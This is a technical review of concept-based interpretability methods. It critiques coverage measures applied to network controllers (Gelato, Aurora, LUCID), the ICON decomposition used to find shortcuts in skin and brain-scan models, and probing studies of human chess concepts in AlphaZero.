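The first system, Gelato, chooses the picture quality of streamed video. A service stores each few seconds of video at several quality levels, and Gelato uses the viewer's recent history to pick the level for the next few seconds. *Practically High Performant Neural Adaptive Video Streaming* (Patel, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), by Gelato's designers, describes a trial lasting more than a year, with over 280,000 users, in which Gelato reduced stalls by as much as 75%.

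The second, Aurora, sets how fast a computer sends data over a shared link. Jay, Rotman and colleagues (2019) presented it in *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Perspective on Internet Congestion Control*. Its inputs show whether delays are growing, how they compare with the shortest delay so far, and how many packets the receiver has acknowledged. Its training rewarded throughput and penalised delay and packet loss.

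The third, LUCID (Doriguzzi-Corin, Millar and colleagues, 2020), detects distributed denial-of-service (DDoS) attacks, in which many machines flood a target with traffic. It is a small convolutional network that reads 11 attributes of each packet and classifies the traffic as normal or hostile.

Patel and colleagues made each concept list by giving a language model a survey paper about the field and asking it for the key concepts behind each possible decision. They then edited the lists, making few changes for attack detection, adding concepts for streaming, and removing or adjusting some for congestion control. The final lists had 16 concepts for streaming (such as "rapidly depleting buffer"), 8 for congestion control and 10 for attack detection.

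### From concepts to an explanation

Photographs often come with labels, but recordings of network traffic don't. Agua creates the labels itself and then trains a simpler model to imitate the controller:

1. A language model describes each recorded input in words, using a template and the list of concepts.
2. A text embedding model, which turns text into vectors, converts the descriptions and the concepts. The cosine similarity between a description and a concept determines whether Agua labels the concept low (below 0.2), medium (0.2 to 0.6) or high.
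3. A small network learns to predict these labels from the controller's own latent vector.
4. A linear model learns to predict the controller's decision from the output of step 3. Its weights provide the explanation.

On new inputs, the imitation matched Gelato's decisions 98.3% of the time, Aurora's 93.6% and LUCID's 100%. The best decision trees from Trustee, an earlier method, matched them 94.9%, 23.5% and 99.1% of the time, respectively.

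Patel and colleagues found that very short concept lists did little better than always guessing the most common decision. Adding concepts helped at first and then made little difference. They acknowledge that poor concepts reduce agreement with the controller's decisions and that finding the best list remains difficult. This agreement does not show what share of the latent variance the concepts span, which Niedermayer and colleagues set out to measure.

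### The ratio κ

Their measure, κ, is the variance coverage defined earlier. To compute the projection, they first replace the concept vectors with perpendicular unit vectors that span the same subspace. The projection matrix is QQᵀ, where the columns of Q are these new vectors. For example, the overlapping concept vectors (1, 0, 0) and (1, 1, 0) become (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0). If the three coordinates vary independently with variances 4, 3 and 3, then κ is (4 + 3) ÷ 10, or 70%.

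To validate κ, Niedermayer and colleagues made artificial latent vectors by mixing concepts at random and adding noise. Each concept was a coordinate axis, and they calculated κ from only some of the concepts. In 256 dimensions without noise, κ matched the true share of known concepts. This confirms that the calculation works when concept vectors are exact and perpendicular, but real ones are estimates and often overlap.

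κ fell when they added noise or dimensions, even with every concept on the list. Imagine ten independent concepts with variance 1 each, plus noise of variance 0.01 in every dimension. In 256 dimensions, the concepts cover 10.1 of a total variance of 12.56, or 80%. In 4,096 dimensions they still cover 10.1, but the total is 50.96, so κ is 20%. A low κ can therefore mean that the list is incomplete or that the latent space is noisy.

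### Coverage in 3,096 dimensions

Niedermayer and colleagues used 5,000 inputs for each controller and averaged the results over five parts of the data. They report a latent space of 3,096 dimensions for each. The 16 streaming concepts covered 13.33% of the variance, the 8 congestion concepts 8.65%, and the 10 attack concepts 12.67%. The standard deviations across the five parts were about one percentage point or less.

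The paper gives no baseline for these percentages, but the K/d average for random directions, mentioned earlier, can serve as one. A uniformly random K-dimensional subspace is equally likely to have any orientation, so its average projection matrix is a multiple of the identity. The diagonal entries of a projection onto K dimensions add up to K, so each of the d entries averages K/d.

Random subspaces would cover on average 0.52% of the latent variance for 16 concepts, 0.26% for 8 and 0.32% for 10. Individual random subspaces would typically differ from these averages by less than 0.2 percentage points. The human-chosen concepts cover about 26, 33 and 39 times as much, so chance can't explain their coverage.

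Random directions are a weak baseline, however. Vectors made from irrelevant networking phrases or arbitrary groups of traffic recordings might also score much higher than K/d, because they come from the same kind of data. Computing κ took at most about 0.13 seconds, so testing a thousand sets of these vectors would take a couple of minutes once the vectors were ready.

### Keeping only the leading components

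Niedermayer and colleagues attribute the low coverage to the large number of dimensions. Their second measure, τ\*, therefore ignores the directions in which the latent vectors vary least. It uses PCA to keep just enough leading components to hold a chosen share τ of the variance. They project both the latent vectors and the concept vectors into this smaller space and compute the coverage there, κ(τ). Then

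τ\* = the largest τ for which κ(τ) ≥ 1 − ε

where ε is a small tolerance whose value they don't give. They call a list "comprehensive" if τ\* is at least 90%, "substantial" from 70%, "moderate" from 50% and "limited" below that.

The paper's figure gives τ\* as 63.65% for streaming, 75.73% for congestion control and 57.95% for attack detection. The text gives 57.74%, 75.79% and 62.89%, apparently swapping streaming and attack detection. Either way, τ\* is substantial for congestion control and moderate for the other two. Niedermayer and colleagues infer that a few well-defined concepts are sometimes more valuable than many less relevant ones.

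### Random vectors would get the same τ\*

I don't think τ\* supports that inference, because it hardly depends on which concepts are on the list. Suppose a layer has four components that hold 50%, 30%, 15% and 5% of the variance, and we have two concept vectors. The first two components form a plane that holds 80% of the variance. Any two vectors that aren't parallel after projection onto this plane span it, so coverage is 100%. If we add the third component, two vectors can't span the space, and their coverage is at most 80 ÷ 95, or about 84%. With a small tolerance, τ\* is therefore about 80% for almost any two vectors, including random ones.

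The same argument works for any number of concepts. Write V for the share of variance held by the top K components. For any τ up to V, the reduced space has at most K dimensions, so K vectors can span it and κ(τ) is 1. For a larger τ, the reduced space holds at least τ of the original variance, but no K directions can cover more than V. So κ(τ) is at most V/τ. Putting the two cases together gives

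V ≤ τ\* ≤ V ÷ (1 − ε)

With a tolerance of 1%, τ\* can exceed V by only about 1% of its value. The argument assumes that the projected concept vectors span the reduced space whenever there are enough of them. Random vectors almost always would. Real concept vectors would fail to span it only if some direction in the reduced space were at right angles to all of them.

So τ\* mostly reflects the number of concepts listed and how concentrated the variance is in the latent space. Congestion control ranks first because its top 8 components account for about 76% of the variance, while streaming's top 16 account for only about 64%. Adding a meaningless ninth concept to the congestion control list would raise its score.

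The artificial tests couldn't have exposed this problem. In one test, the measure received half of the concepts, and τ\* stayed closer to the correct answer of 50% than κ did as noise increased. But if all the concepts vary equally, the top half of the components also accounts for about 50% of the noise-free variance. An equal number of random vectors would also have passed the noise-free test.

Niedermayer and colleagues also give a proof that κ(τ) never increases as τ increases. The proof assumes that the concept vectors don't favour low-variance directions, which an audit of the list should check.

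### How close the lists come to the maximum

τ\* is a poor guide to the concepts, but it provides a second reference point because it is a good estimate of V, the highest κ that a list of that length could reach. The last two columns below use this estimate, which Niedermayer and colleagues don't make.

| Controller | Concepts | κ | Random subspace | Best possible, from τ\* | κ ÷ best possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
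| Video streaming | 16 | 13.33% | 0.52% | 63.65% | 21% |
| Congestion control | 8 | 8.65% | 0.26% | 75.73% | 11% |
| Attack detection | 10 | 12.67% | 0.32% | 57.95% | 22% |

Congestion control ranks first on τ\* but last in the final column. It would still be last with the values from the running text, which would make that column 23%, 11% and 20%.

These ratios are valid only if ε is small, both measures used the same inputs, and the researchers subtracted the average latent vector before running PCA. Without that subtraction, the first component could mostly represent the average, which would make the estimated maximum wrong.

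The comparison also limits how much of the concepts' low coverage we can blame on high dimensionality. In the same 3,096 dimensions, one set of 16 directions would cover about 64% of the variance for streaming, while the chosen concepts cover 13%. Noise spread evenly across the space can't explain that gap of about 50 points.

A ratio of 21% isn't necessarily bad. Principal components are chosen only for their variance and may have no simple meaning, so a list that people can understand may never come close to the maximum. We would need ratios for other human-made lists to know whether these three are unusually poor.

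### Which latent space did they measure?

It's strange that three different networks all have a latent space with 3,096 dimensions. Jay and colleagues' published design for Aurora has two hidden layers with only 32 and 16 neurons. Patel and colleagues may have used a larger version, since their version chooses among a fixed set of rate changes, but that wouldn't explain why all three networks have the same number of dimensions.

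The measurements may instead come from the text embeddings in step 2 of Agua, though the evidence for this is only suggestive. Patel and colleagues used OpenAI's large embedding model in their main version, and OpenAI's *Vector embeddings* guide gives the default length of its embeddings as 3,072, which is close to 3,096 but not equal. Niedermayer and colleagues also say they designed τ\* partly for embeddings from language models.

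If the vectors are text embeddings, κ measures how far the concepts account for differences between written descriptions of the traffic. A language model generated these descriptions from a prompt that included the concept list, so some of the coverage would be built in. In that case, κ also would not directly measure anything about the controllers' own activations, which Agua uses to produce its explanations.

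### Geography without addresses

Niedermayer and colleagues also divide the coverage among the concepts with Shapley values. For attack detection, "low-and-slow attack indicators" came first when they used all the dimensions. When they kept only the leading components, "geographic irregularities", "typical application behavior" and "high request rates" became more important. They regard this as a sign that the second ranking is more meaningful, because these concepts are known signs of an attack. (The objection to τ\* doesn't make this ranking empty, because the division of credit still depends on the concept vectors.)

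But LUCID's inputs contain almost no information about where traffic comes from. Doriguzzi-Corin and colleagues left out IP addresses so that the model wouldn't rely on particular machines, and Patel and colleagues say they followed LUCID's procedure for preparing the data. The concept therefore seems to break Agua's rule that it should be possible to infer each concept from the controller's inputs.

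The vector for "geographic irregularities" might have captured something else that varies with location, such as timing. If the latent space consists of text embeddings, a simpler explanation is that the language model was asked to describe the traffic in terms that included geography. In either case, a concept can be credited with variance even if the network doesn't represent it.

The congestion results raise a similar doubt. "Increasing packet loss" and "rapidly increasing latency" became more important in the reduced space, and Niedermayer and colleagues note that packet loss is crucial to older, rule-based congestion control. Aurora's reward includes both packet loss and latency, so it would be surprising if Aurora ignored them. But its designers wanted it to respond to loss differently from the older methods, so agreement with those methods is weak evidence about how Aurora works.

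### Useful concepts and unimportant variance

A concept list with low coverage can still be useful. Patel and colleagues used theirs to investigate why Aurora's sending rate fluctuated on a stable connection. The explanations repeatedly showed "rapidly increasing latency", which suggested that Aurora was estimating the delay incorrectly. The researchers added average latency as an input, extended Aurora's history from 10 to 15 steps, and retrained it. Its sending rate then stayed close to the link's full capacity. They also changed some training settings, so we can't tell how much the extra latency information helped, but the concepts did lead them to a sensible repair.

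Niedermayer and colleagues acknowledge the opposite problem, that their method may miss features that vary little but are critical to decisions, as in the example with two coordinates. They suggest adding gradient-based measures.

Aurora's response to packet loss could involve such a feature. TCP CUBIC, the default congestion control method in Linux, cuts its sending rate after any loss. Jay and colleagues tested a controller built in the same framework as Aurora on a link that dropped 1% of packets at random. It often sped up after a random loss but avoided speeding up when the loss came from congestion. None of the eight concepts directly describes the difference between random and congestion losses, though "increasing packet loss" and "rapidly increasing latency" together might partly capture it. If random losses were rare in the 5,000 inputs, adding a concept for this difference would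 hardly change κ, even if the difference determined whether Aurora sped up or slowed down.

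## Medical image models and the variance that concept labels leave unexplained

Hospitals and research studies record a lot about each patient besides the image, such as age, sex, income and scanner settings. An auditor can use these records as concept labels and measure how much of the variance in the latent space they predict. This measure of coverage differs from the one used for the network controllers, which was how much variance lies along the concept vectors. In *ICON decomposition*, Rane, Simnacher and colleagues (2026) developed a way to measure coverage from labels and used it to look for shortcuts in models of skin cancer, binge drinking and brain age.

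Medical labels tend to be correlated. Older people are more often retired, for example, so a score for "retired" may really reflect age.

### A colour that the network ignored

One defence of TCAV was that people can test a single concept without knowing what else the network represents. In *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)*, Goyal, Feder and colleagues (2019) tried this in a case where they knew the answer. Each image showed one bar, and a network learned to tell horizontal bars from vertical ones. In the training images, 90% of the horizontal bars were red and 90% of the vertical ones were green.

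With enough training data, the network learned to ignore colour. Its answer stayed the same when the researchers changed only a bar's colour. Yet the TCAV score for colour was 1.0, the maximum. When they repeated the experiment with colour and orientation uncorrelated, TCAV correctly gave colour no importance.

Goyal and colleagues suspect that the correlation misled TCAV. A vector that separates red bars from green ones in such data may also point partly towards "horizontal", and a slight tilt is enough for the maximum score, as in the earlier example with two coordinates. Their own measure, the causal concept effect, avoids this by changing the concept directly:

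CaCE = E[f(x) | do(C = 1)] − E[f(x) | do(C = 0)]

E is an average over images, and "do" means that the researcher sets the concept instead of selecting images that already have it. The effect was zero for colour in both experiments.

This measure also examines one concept at a time, and its result is correct. Testing a concept alone is therefore reliable if the researcher can change only that concept, or has images in which it is uncorrelated with every other relevant feature. Both conditions are rare in medicine. For example, nobody can edit a brain scan to change only the patient's sex. Goyal and colleagues used a generative model to alter more complex images, but acknowledge that it can learn the same correlations, for example by adding cars when it is used to add bicycles.

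### How one concept gets credit for another

Statisticians call this problem omitted-variable bias. Suppose an activation in a brain-scan model follows the patient's sex exactly and ignores height. Put all three on a scale with variance 1, and let sex and height have a correlation r of 0.8 (an invented figure). If an auditor predicts the activation from height alone, the slope is

slope = effect of height + r × effect of sex = 0 + 0.8 × 1 = 0.8

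Height then seems to explain 0.8², or 64%, of the activation's variance. More data won't correct this, because height does predict the activation. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) adds that many probes can predict a concept equally well from different directions, so their accuracy doesn't reveal which direction the model uses, if any. *Decodability Is Not Validity* (2026) gives an example from language models, where a score for a reviewer's opinion of the service may also change with their opinion of the food.

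Including both labels in the regression fixes this. *I Bet You Did Not Mean That* (2024) draws the same distinction between a concept's marginal importance, measured alone, and its conditional importance, measured given the other concepts. But sex and height predict much of the same variance, so the analyst has to choose a rule for dividing it between them. The table applies four such rules to the activation above and to a second activation equal to the sum of sex and height.

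| Rule for dividing the variance | Activation follows sex only (sex / height) | Activation follows both equally (sex / height) |
|---|---|---|
| Score each label alone | 100% / 64% | 90% / 90% |
| Credit only what each adds to the other | 36% / 0% | 10% / 10% |
| Average over both orders (Shapley) | 68% / 32% | 50% / 50% |
| Stronger label first | 100% / 0% | 90% / 10% |

ICON uses the last rule, which is exactly right for the first activation. For the second, however, it assigns 90% to whichever label happens to score slightly higher in the sample. The data can't show which label the shared variance belongs to, and Rane and colleagues present their rule as a convention. They chose it because it gives few false alarms when screening for shortcuts, but it can make two shortcuts that usually occur together look like one.

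### The ICON method

The auditor starts with two tables that have one row per image. H contains the layer's activations. C contains the concept labels and also the outcome, which is whatever the model was trained to predict. After scaling every column to mean 0 and variance 1, the auditor proceeds as follows:

1. Use partial least squares to find a weighted sum of the activations, h = Hu, and a weighted sum of the labels, c = Cv, with the largest possible covariance. The weight vectors u and v both have length one. The label sum might be 0.8 × sex + 0.6 × height, for example. The method is named after these sums, which Rane and colleagues call Independent Canonical Concepts.
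2. Subtract from each table what its own sum accounts for, and repeat on what is left. Each new activation sum is uncorrelated with the earlier ones, so their variances can be added without counting anything twice. Stop when a new pair accounts for less than 1% of the total squared covariance between the two tables.
3. Regress each activation sum hᵢ on all the labels to find Rᵢ², the proportion of its variance that they explain. The pair's share of the layer is then

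   shareᵢ = ‖γᵢ‖² × Var(hᵢ) × Rᵢ² ÷ Var(H)

   where γᵢ lists how strongly each activation follows hᵢ.
4. Divide this share among the labels. Enter them into the regression one at a time, starting with the largest squared weight in v, and credit each with only the variance it adds. This is a Type I, or sequential, sum of squares.
5. Add up each label's credit over all the pairs. Whatever remains is the unexplained share.

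The credits and the unexplained share always add up to 1, so an auditor can compare layers of different sizes. By contrast, *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* warns that its measure, which treats each feature separately, could attribute the same variance to two features.

The outcome is on the list to absorb variance from labels that merely track it. It also stands in for real but unlabelled signs of disease. *Debiasing Concept-based Explanations with Causal Analysis* (Bahadori and Heckerman, 2020) had earlier used a two-stage regression to remove confounding from concept explanations, and it also allowed for incomplete lists.

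### Labels and directions measure different things

Suppose a layer has two independent activations, each with variance 4. Half of the images show a band-aid, which raises the first activation by 2. The band-aid accounts for 0.5 × 0.5 × 2² = 1 unit of the first activation's variance, and the other 3 units have other causes.

A concept vector along the first activation has a variance coverage of 4 ÷ 8, or 50%, but the annotators' "band-aid" label explains only 1 ÷ 8, or 12.5%, of the variance. Variance coverage is higher because it counts all variation along that direction, even what the label doesn't record. Some of this unrecorded variation may belong to the concept, since a yes-or-no label can't record a band-aid's size or colour. The rest may come from something unrelated, such as skin tone.

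Label-explained variance can never exceed the variance coverage of the directions in which the labels shift the activations on average, because the predicted activations lie entirely within those directions. ICON's percentages are still not directly comparable with κ, the coverage measured for the network controllers, because ICON first rescales every activation to the same variance. After this rescaling, the two coordinates with variances 9 and 1 in the first example would count equally.

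### Simulated images with known causes

Rane and colleagues first tested ICON on small artificial images made of simple shapes. Sixteen attributes determined how each image looked. They created 100 concepts, 15 of which influenced the images. The other 85 did not, but 60 of them were correlated with one that did. They trained 90 networks and audited each with 500 images and 30 of the concepts.

They knew each concept's true importance because they controlled how the images were made. They defined it as the proportion of a layer's variance that came from varying that concept. They scaled each method's scores to add up to 1, did the same for the true values, and compared the two using the 0-to-1 error that Kumar and Ahuja used for class probabilities, where 0 is a perfect match.

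ICON's average error was 0.34 at the second-to-last hidden layer and 0.22 at the last one, compared with 0.52 and 0.39 for the best of seven other methods at each layer. At the output, which is a single number, a standard regression measure had a slightly lower error than ICON (0.14 against 0.15).

Most of ICON's advantage came from rejecting irrelevant concepts. As the correlation between irrelevant concepts and a relevant one rose from 0 to 0.6, the irrelevant concepts' scores grew by a factor of 8 to 12 with linear probes, but by a factor of at most 1.2 with ICON. ICON's error also stayed low with long concept lists. With all 100 concepts, it was about 0.20 at the last hidden layer, while the other methods' errors ranged from 0.40 to 0.85. This is useful because *Estimation of Concept Explanations Should be Uncertainty Aware* (2023) shows that, with a standard linear method and noisy concept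 scores, the risk of ranking an irrelevant concept above a relevant one rises rapidly as the list grows.

The test suits ICON in some ways. It defines importance as a share of variance. ICON measures this share, as do the best competitors at both hidden layers, but probes and TCAV do not. The 16 attributes also varied independently, so the simulation never included two correlated concepts that both influenced the images, the case in which the stronger-first rule goes wrong. The researchers rescaled the scores to add up to 1, so the comparison doesn't test whether the unexplained share is accurate.

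True importance in this simulation also isn't the same as importance to the answer. Concepts that were visible in the images but irrelevant to the outcome accounted for 72–84% of true importance at the second-to-last hidden layer, but only 1–2% at the output.

### A microscope lens in skin images

The next test used about 24,500 images of skin conditions from the ISIC 2019 collection. Rane and colleagues inserted a dark microscope-lens border into 0% to 90% of the melanoma images, in steps of 10%, and trained a VGG-16 network on each of the ten versions of the dataset. The networks learned to rely on the border. The network trained with 90% of melanomas marked was 7 percentage points more accurate on similarly marked test images than on clean ones.

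ICON's score for the border rose from about 0% to 43% of the explained variance in the output. To check for false alarms, the researchers audited the network that had never seen the border in training, using images where the border's correlation with melanoma increased from 0.30 to 0.94. ICON's score for the border was below 1% in the last two layers. The linear probe's score rose with the correlation, to as much as 12% of the total.

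They then audited the network trained with 40% of melanomas marked, using images that also contained a timestamp. None of this network's training images had a timestamp, and ICON again gave it less than 1%. The difference-in-averages vectors that Pahde and colleagues recommend gave it about 9%, as expected, since these vectors don't separate correlated concepts. The score from classifier-based vectors varied between 0.5% and 11%. *Visual concept ranking uncovers medical shortcuts used by large multimodal models* (2026) raises a similar concern about audits based on correlations. Its example is a well-trained model that relies on opacities in the lungs and doesn't use a shortcut present in the data.

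Comparing layers also helped. The early layers of both the clean network and the 40% network encoded the border, as expected for something plainly visible. From four layers before the output, the clean network had filtered it out, but the border kept a large share in the 40% network. TCAV scores are harder to compare across layers. In 14% of cases in an ImageNet test by Nicolson and colleagues, the scores from at least a quarter of the layers differed from the rest on the direction of a concept's effect.

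The list contained nine artefacts, such as rulers and skin markings, and nine diagnoses. These 18 labels left about 80% or more of the variance unexplained at every hidden layer the researchers examined. At the output, the unexplained share was about 55% for the clean network and 42% for the 40% network, which had the shortcut. The share was smaller for the 40% network because its shortcut was on the list, so a small unexplained share does not show that a model is sound.

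A large share of unexplained variance at a hidden layer doesn't mean that the concept list misses most of what determines the diagnosis. As with the ResNet-50 discussed earlier, many directions in the layer just before the output can't affect the output. VGG-16's last hidden layer normally has 4,096 activations, but nine class scores can depend on at most nine directions in that layer.

### Binge drinking and sex

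The researchers then turned to brain scans from UK Biobank, a large British health study, where nobody knew the right answer. Earlier work had predicted binge drinking from adolescents' brain scans, and they wanted to see if this also worked in middle-aged and older people. They trained a network on about 6,000 participants who reported binge drinking either at least weekly or never. The network was right 60.0% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

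The 30 concepts covered demographics, health, cognitive tests, income and scanner settings. According to ICON, sex explained about 40% of the variance in the output, more than any other concept, and binge-drinking status explained almost no additional variance. A linear probe also ranked sex highly, but it assigned importance to binge-drinking status, body mass index and a history of addiction too, so its results left open whether the network had found a real sign of binge drinking.

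To check, Rane and colleagues retrained the network on a sample in which sex and binge drinking were uncorrelated, and accuracy fell to 53.3%. A rough calculation supports their conclusion. In the original sample, the correlation between sex and binge drinking was about 0.23. If both were split about evenly, someone who guessed from sex alone would be right 61.5% of the time ((1 + 0.23) ÷ 2), and the network did no better. A second type of network reached 61.2%, and sex explained about 46% of its output.

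The remaining 3.3 points above chance may reflect a faint sign of binge drinking in the scans, since the standard error with about 1,200 test participants is roughly 1.4 points. Retraining also measures what a new network can learn without the correlation, which differs slightly from what the first network used.

### Brain age

Some researchers estimate a person's age from a brain scan and treat the gap between the estimate and the person's real age as a possible sign of disease. The gap would be less useful if the estimate depended on scanner settings or social circumstances. Rane and colleagues trained a network on 10,000 healthy participants and audited it on 5,000 others, for whom its average error was 2.89 years.

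At the output, age explained about 77% of the variance, the 30 other concepts together explained less than 1%, and about 22% remained unexplained. The linear probe instead gave high scores to many concepts and ranked employment status second, after age. The table shows each method's five highest-ranked concepts other than age. The two lists overlap, so they contain eight concepts in total.

| Concept | ICON share of output variance | Probe score | Change in error without the link to age (years) | Prediction depends on it, given age and the rest? |
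|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scan date | 0.4% | 0.001 | not testable | yes |
| Reaction time | 0.1% | 0.082 | +0.010 | yes |
| Alcohol use | 0.1% | 0.007 | −0.031 | yes |
| Scanner table position | 0.1% | 0.000 | −0.069 | no |
| Systolic blood pressure | 0.1% | 0.072 | +0.038 | no |
| Household income | 0.0% | 0.072 | +0.024 | no |
| Sex | 0.0% | 0.108 | −0.002 | no |
| Employment status | 0.0% | 0.360 | not testable | no |

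The last two columns show the researchers' checks. For the first check, they drew two groups of participants with the same age distribution. The concept kept its usual correlation with age in one group and had no correlation with age in the other. If the network used income as a stand-in for age, its error should be larger in the second group. None of the six differences was statistically significant. They could not run this test for employment status, the probe's top concept, partly because the youngest age group contained no retired people.

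The second check predicts both the network's output and the concept from age and the other seven concepts, then tests whether the two sets of prediction errors are correlated. It uses random forests (collections of decision trees), so it can handle nonlinear relationships. It found a dependence for the three concepts that ICON ranked highest after age. Blood pressure narrowly missed the threshold, with a P value of 0.0065 against a limit of 0.00625.

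This is encouraging for ICON, but the second check measures almost the same thing as ICON, which is what a concept adds once age is known. The probe can predict a person's employment status from the network's estimate of their age because retired people are older. That prediction is correct, but it doesn't show that the network detects signs of employment.

The 77% is also less informative than it seems. The network outputs a single number, so the share explained by age is the squared correlation between estimated and true age, a measure of the network's accuracy. Because age is included as the outcome, a network that predicted it perfectly would have an unexplained share of zero even with an empty concept list. A less accurate network would have a larger unexplained share with the same list.

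Age leaves about 23% of the variance unexplained, and this remainder is close to the brain-age gap that researchers want to understand. The 30 concepts explain less than one percentage point of it. Rane and colleagues take the remaining 22% as a sign that the list of concepts is inadequate, and the list is certainly inadequate as an explanation of the gap. But some of the gap may come from noise in the scans, which no concept could explain.

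### What the unexplained share contains

Rane and colleagues acknowledge that the unexplained share includes both missing concepts and listed concepts that the network encodes nonlinearly. For example, an activation could be high for the youngest and oldest patients and low for everyone in between. Age would completely determine the activation, but a linear regression on age might explain none of its variance. Coarse labels also add to the unexplained share, as with the band-aids of different sizes.

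In a small audit, by contrast, ICON probably understates what the labels miss, because it fits and scores its regressions on the same images. In an ordinary regression, q random labels explain on average q ÷ (n − 1) of the variance in n images by chance. That share is under 1% for the skin and brain-age audits, but about 12% for 30 labels and 250 images, the sample size at which ICON's error levelled off in the simulation.

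The size of the unexplained share also does not show what is missing. *DDxBasis* (2026) tested a shortcut that was not on the concept list, a green dot drawn on skin images as a shortcut for melanoma. In a model with 144 listed concepts, the dot's influence was spread over 12 units, which were different each time the model was trained. When the model learned its own set of axes instead, one end of a single axis carried most of the dot's evidence for melanoma (83% and 74% in the two figures reported). An image-and-text model then labelled it "a green dot".

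A missing concept can also distort the scores of the listed concepts, because ICON corrects only for correlations among the labels it receives. If the binge-drinking audit had left out sex, ICON could have attributed some of the network's use of sex to correlated concepts such as body mass index, as happened with height in the calculation with one label. So even an auditor who cares about only one concept needs to list every correlated concept that the network uses.

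## AlphaZero and the chess concepts people did not supply

Chess players have a large vocabulary for describing positions, with terms such as "pin", "passed pawn" and "king safety". Programmers have turned many of these terms into formulas, so a computer can label any position exactly, without the coarse labels that complicated the medical audits. Chess should therefore be an easy case for a human concept list. But the best chess programs play far better than people, so they may also use ideas that no player has named.

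DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, without seeing any human games. Its neural network takes a position and computes a probability for each move and a value v, the expected result of the game. Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS) then uses the network to explore possible continuations. The network's main body has 20 blocks of layers. Each block outputs 256 activations for each of the 64 squares, so the latent space at each block has 16,384 dimensions.

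### Human concepts inside AlphaZero

In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) tested the network for human concepts. They defined a concept as any function that assigns a number to a chess position. "Bishop pair", for example, is 1 if the player to move has both a light-squared and a dark-squared bishop, and 0 otherwise.

The researchers took many of their concepts from Stockfish 8, a chess engine that evaluates positions with a hand-written formula whose terms include material, mobility, threats and king safety. They wrote another 116 concepts themselves, such as forks, pins and features of the pawn structure. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) explains that they chose such an old engine because it was AlphaZero's opponent in its evaluation matches, and because a widely read chess book analyses those games.

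McGrath and colleagues trained linear probes for each concept on up to 100,000 positions from human games, with a penalty that kept each probe to a small number of activations. They trained probes for every block and at many points in AlphaZero's training, then scored them on new positions. They used r², the share of the concept's variation that the probe predicts, for numerical concepts, and accuracy, rescaled so that guessing scores zero, for yes-or-no concepts. They also trained probes on the raw board and on an untrained network as baselines.

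Many concepts were hard to predict for roughly the first 32,000 of a million training steps and then became much easier. In a longer preprint, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021) report that from 64,000 steps onwards, probes after ten blocks predicted Stockfish's total score with an r² above 0.75. Probes could also detect whether the player could capture the opponent's queen and whether the opponent was threatening checkmate on the next move. The network therefore does some lookahead before the search begins.

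Other concepts were less predictable. Pawn concepts scored worst, and a few concepts scored close to zero everywhere. The penalty may partly explain the pawn results, because there are usually more pawns than any other type of piece and a probe may need many activations to track them. "Threats" and "imbalance" were easiest to predict from early blocks and much harder to predict from later ones. The network might discard this information after using it, or encode it in a nonlinear form that the probes can't read.

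In 12 of the probes' most extreme errors, the probe rated White's position much higher than Stockfish did, and in all 12 White could take Black's queen. The researchers suggest that AlphaZero's network has to evaluate positions in the middle of an exchange, whereas Stockfish's formula doesn't, because Stockfish's search continues until the exchange is over. So the probe had found something close to Stockfish's score, but it differed systematically in a way that isn't clear from the name "Stockfish score".

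### From decoding a concept to using it

To relate the concepts to AlphaZero's output, McGrath and colleagues predicted its value v from six Stockfish terms:

v ≈ tanh(w · c + b)

Here c lists the six concept values, w contains their weights, and tanh keeps the result between −1 and 1. Material became important early in training, while king safety, threats and mobility gained most of their weight after about 32,000 steps. Imbalance ended with a weight near zero. In a separate model that used only piece counts, the weights approached the piece values given in chess books.

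Kramnik, a former world champion and one of the researchers, found a similar order by comparing games between successive versions of the network, without having seen these results. He thought the 32,000-step version had a solid grasp of material and that later versions differed mainly in their understanding of king safety.

We can use the weights to compare the six concepts with one another, but not to measure how much of AlphaZero's evaluation the concepts miss. That depends on how closely the formula matches v, which is a question about output completeness. Even a perfect match would leave out the network's other output, the move probabilities.

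*The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* instead measures how much each Stockfish concept would change on average if moves were chosen with the probabilities a layer gives them. Suppose a layer gives a 60% probability to a move that raises mobility by 2 and 40% to a move that lowers it by 1. The expected change is 0.6 × 2 − 0.4 × 1 = 0.8, so the layer's moves raise mobility on average. This measure is closer than a probe score to how the network uses a concept, but it still covers only human-chosen concepts.

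### Why good probe scores don't show coverage

A probe predicts a concept from a layer's activations, whereas the ICON method predicted the activations from concept labels. Only the second approach measures how much of the layer's variance the labels explain. If a layer had 16,384 independent activations of equal variance, and one of them equaled Stockfish's score, a probe for the score would have an r² of 1, yet the score would explain only 1/16,384 of the layer's variance, about 0.006%. The other activations could encode anything without lowering the probe's r².

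Every concept on the list is a function of the board. A network that only copied the board from block to block would contain all the information needed to compute them, which is why the baselines matter. Improvement over the baselines shows that AlphaZero's network makes human concepts easier to read, which is striking because it never saw a human game. The improvement does not show what else the network represents.

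McGrath and colleagues found that most concept scores stopped rising after about the tenth of AlphaZero's 20 blocks. They concluded that they were probing only the earlier layers with these concepts, and that the later layers were either choosing moves or computing features outside their list.

To look beyond the list, they turned to concept discovery, as other researchers have done with image models. They used non-negative matrix factorisation, which describes the 256 activations at each square as a sum of a few shared patterns, or factors, with no negative amounts:

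Z ≈ ΩF

Each row of Z holds the activations for one square in one position, each row of F is a factor, and Ω records how strongly each factor is present. The researchers extracted 36 factors from each block, 720 in total, and drew them on the board to see where they were active.

Some factors had a clear meaning. One showed possible diagonal moves, another showed how many of the opponent's pieces could reach each square, and a third seemed to mark good moves for the player. Most factors in the later blocks remained unexplained. Some of these may represent unfamiliar chess ideas, but the researchers also suggest more ordinary explanations, such as using the wrong number of factors or wrongly assuming that activations at a square describe that part of the board.

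In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) found a similar pattern in another chess network, which has 270 million parameters and plays at grandmaster level. They could detect concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85% accuracy in early layers, but only 50–65% in deeper ones. They call the deeper representations "alien". That goes a little beyond the evidence, because accuracy would also fall if the network had already used the concepts and its deeper layers were converting the results into a choice of move.

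### Searching for concepts that only the machine knows

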